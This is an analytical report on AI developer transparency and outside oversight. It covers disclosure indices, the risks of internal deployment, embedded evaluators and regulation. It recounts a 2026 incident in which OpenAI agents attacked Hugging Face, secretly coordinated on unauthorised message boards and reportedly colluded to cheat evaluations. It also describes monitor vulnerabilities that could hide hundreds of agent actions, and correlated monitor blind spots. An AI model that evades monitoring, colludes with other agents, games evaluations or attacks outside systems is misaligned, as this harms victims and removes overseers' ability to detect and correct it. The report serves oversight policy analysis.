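Google's competitors built their language models on its published transformer design. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had become much less willing to share such work. Current and former researchers said the company had made its review stricter and imposed a six-month wait on generative AI papers it considered strategic. They said the company was also reluctant to release results that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than other models. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

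Six months is a long delay in this field, because the leading model on Epoch AI's index has typically held its place for about seven weeks. By the time a delayed paper appears, several later leaders may have already improved on the methods it describes. Outsiders can still learn from the paper, but they get it too late to question the model when that matters most.

Competition from OpenAI was probably a bigger reason for the new rules than the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind. Google had more to lose from publishing once OpenAI had turned Google's own research into a successful product. Merging competitors might therefore remove one motive for secrecy, but Google merged two of its own laboratories. This left its competitors in place and put more of its research under one publication policy.

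A week before the *Financial Times* report, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known risks. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the release, when people had already been using the model in Google's free chatbot for more than two weeks.

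In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its model. Both sides may have been right on the facts. Testing by a government institute can make a model safer, but other researchers can't judge the tests until somebody publishes them.

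### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured such disclosure across the industry since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each "yes". Some questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Others cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and how people use it after release.

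For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves and let companies contest the scores. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, which led some to disclose information for the first time. They revised the questions for the 2025 edition.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 36 | 40 | 54 | 48 |
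| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 51 | 47 | 60 | 49 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 46 | 41 | 31 | 35 |

The set of companies changed each time, which affects the overall average, but the average for the four frontier developers in the table also rose and then fell, from about 45 to 52 to 38. The new questions probably explain some of the fall, but Meta's drop is so large that they are unlikely to explain all of it. The drop is also consistent with Meta publishing a long technical report on Llama 3 but none on Llama 4.

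IBM scored 95 in 2025 and xAI scored 14. IBM isn't a frontier developer and has fewer secrets that competitors want, but its score shows that a large company can answer nearly all the questions. Developers that publish their models' weights can still score low, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did. A researcher can examine their models in detail and still not know what text the developers trained them on.

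The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe. It also focuses on each company's public flagship model, but the company's most capable system may be unreleased.

### Models used only inside the company

Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model within the company, whether or not it later releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, explains why this could be dangerous. A developer has good reason to use its best system on its own research, because better research produces a better system. Staff may give that system access to code, computing power and the training of its successors, often with fewer safeguards than the company would put on a public product.

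They describe two ways this could go badly. A system that secretly pursues its own aims could influence the training of later systems, making the problem harder to find each time. Or a system could work as intended and give the company enormous power before any government noticed. They recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, decide who may use each system and for what, and tell selected government bodies about each system's abilities. They also want companies and governments to prepare emergency plans together.

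Many existing rules miss internal deployment because they take effect when a developer releases a model. Companies usually publish model cards at release. Most of the duties that the European Union's AI Act sets for general-purpose models apply once the models are placed on the market, and the Act excludes research and testing before that. This timing made sense when the main danger was a customer misusing a product, but it makes less sense when thousands of copies of an unreleased model can work inside a company for months.

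California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is an exception. It requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can keep these summaries confidential, so independent researchers might not see them.

Developers have also voluntarily let outsiders examine internal models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February to March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This is the best evidence that a small organisation can inspect several rivals at once without a merger. But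 the assessment covered four weeks, and OpenAI's models started causing serious problems about two months after it ended.

### Who learned what about the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and the investigators' own accounts show that outsiders learned about the attack in stages.

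| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| From May | Agents used unauthorised message boards during training | Outsiders learned this in August |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI described the earlier message boards at the Black Hat security conference | The public |
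| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports | The public |

Signs of trouble had appeared inside OpenAI well before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the company had missed a chance to act earlier. Hugging Face, a separate company, announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out who was behind it. The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, and outsiders learned the full extent of this only when OpenAI chose to describe it. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI, no outside victim could have raised the alarm.

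Hugging Face also benefited from having access to another developer's model. When OpenAI's safeguards against misuse blocked Hugging Face's engineers from studying the breach with OpenAI's tools, they used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Defense One (2026). If there had been only one supplier of strong models, they would have had to ask for help from the company whose agents had attacked them.

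Checking the released product would not have been enough to prevent the attack. On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI had given METR the model and its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve publication. By the time the evaluation came out, the agents had been using message boards in training for weeks. OpenAI later attributed the attack mainly to a research prototype that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity.

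### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI then let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The company gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw chains of thought and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment. They could state in their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

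The investigators had unusually deep access, which let them produce a detailed account of how the agents behaved and why. However, in a post introducing the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists important questions that their agreement with OpenAI excluded: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Nearly all their data came from 7–13 July, so they couldn't examine the message boards used in May or the activity that continued after 13 July. They also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it was published.

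A separate pilot covered some of what was missing. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA reports that they found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

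The amount of material to inspect depends more on how many agents a company runs than on how many companies there are. The main investigation report covered one incident at one company, and three people still didn't have time to read all the transcripts carefully. If two developers merged, inspectors would negotiate with one legal department instead of two, but they would have just as many transcripts to read.

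### Why similar models are weak checks on each other

The investigators coped by giving much of the analysis to AI agents. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and found the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt added, in a post quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Because OpenAI provided the credits, the agents presumably ran on its models, which would mean that models closely related to those under investigation did part of the analysis.

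Such a check is useful only if the two models make different mistakes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a way to measure this. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 65 percent of questions. If they agree on 80 percent, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as their accuracy predicts. The full version uses the probability each model gives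 to every answer, which provides more information than its final choice alone.

Goel and colleagues asked language models to grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for how good those models were. Across 130 models from a public leaderboard, the more capable models also made more similar mistakes. When a strong model was trained on a weaker one's answers, it improved more if the two knew different things.

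Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared over 350 models on two leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, the figure would be 33 percent. Models from the same company or with the same network design had more errors in common. But the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

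The effect on monitoring can be large. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of an agent's harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 percent. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

0.01 + 0.09ρ

At ρ = 0.5 this is 5.5 percent, so the pair would miss 55 of 1,000 harmful actions instead of 10. Consolidation tends to raise ρ, since a developer with one flagship model will often use that model, or a smaller one trained to imitate it, as the monitor. But keeping companies separate won't bring ρ close to zero if their best models make the same mistakes.

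These studies used test questions with known answers. Some of the agreement may come from badly written questions or from wrong options that would also tempt people. For oversight, it matters more whether models also overlook the same kinds of deliberate misbehaviour. A developer could test this by planting harmful actions in its own transcripts and comparing which ones each monitor missed.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

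In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman was responding to Anthropic's pledge. Competition can therefore sometimes push companies towards openness as well as secrecy.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. An evaluator that hopes to sell consulting services to a developer, or alongside it, has a reason to soften its criticism.

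Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model design. METR can then say what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

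METR is the only evaluator with this much access so far. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval for anything they publish. METR's access has already helped outsiders learn about internal deployment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern that followed a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Anthropic had previously published its own figures on the speedup, based partly on ratings by its own models.

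OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
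| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers can tell whether Apollo found no problem or had no chance to look.

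These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. An OpenAI employee can read internal messages and talk to any colleague. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said talking to employees helps evaluators find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

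thezvi notices a larger gap, which is that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. He still welcomes the programme as a first step, which seems fair, since the assessors are competent and OpenAI had no legal duty to invite them. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. That purchase would have turned an outside evaluator into a department of the company it was evaluating.

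Employees are another source of information, and OpenAI may have made them more cautious. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the researchers' messages, but even a justified dismissal could make other employees avoid talking to evaluators.

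All three researchers later criticised OpenAI's November terms in public. They could compare the new terms with Altman's promise and with the negotiations they had seen from inside. This is some evidence that former employees are an important check. The public could also compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's, but a single national project would have no such competitor.

### The White House accord, the EU and state law

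The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models in training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. Because the first layer covers training, the accord applies to models that a company never releases.

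The accord has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an evaluator and negotiate what that evaluator may see. OpenAI presented its November programme as part of its commitments under the accord. If that programme satisfies the accord, a company can comply while deciding which models and staff its auditor sees. The accord also gives no one legal power to act against a company that refuses to comply.

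The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials have since met the companies and set a deadline. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it.

The EU has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

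| Remedy | Who inspects | What they may see | If the company refuses | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's highest tier | METR | Nearly what an employee sees | METR can object publicly | Six researchers have access |
| OpenAI's pilots | Four organisations | Agreed models, records and staff | Apollo can report the limits on its work | Agreements signed in November |
| White House accord | An evaluator each company chooses | Whatever the two agree | No legal penalty | Task force has set a deadline |
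| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | Documents, model and source code | A fine or market restrictions | Powers in force for four months |

No single outside body has both the strongest access and the strongest penalties. METR can study unreleased models at Anthropic but can't force Anthropic to keep letting it in. The Commission can compel a company to cooperate, but its powers mainly concern models on the European market, and the prototype behind most of the July attack was never meant for sale. A law could combine access and penalties by giving an inspector the right to examine internal models above a certain capability, whether or not the developer plans to release them.

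Illinois has a state law on audits. A legal requirement would still apply after a company's management changes or public interest fades, whereas the company may drop a voluntary promise. The audits' usefulness will depend on whether auditors can examine models in internal use, and on who chooses and pays the auditors.

Lawsuits can also reveal internal events. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI can contest the number and the description, but the state can use the lawsuit to seek internal records that the company would not have shown to an invited evaluator.
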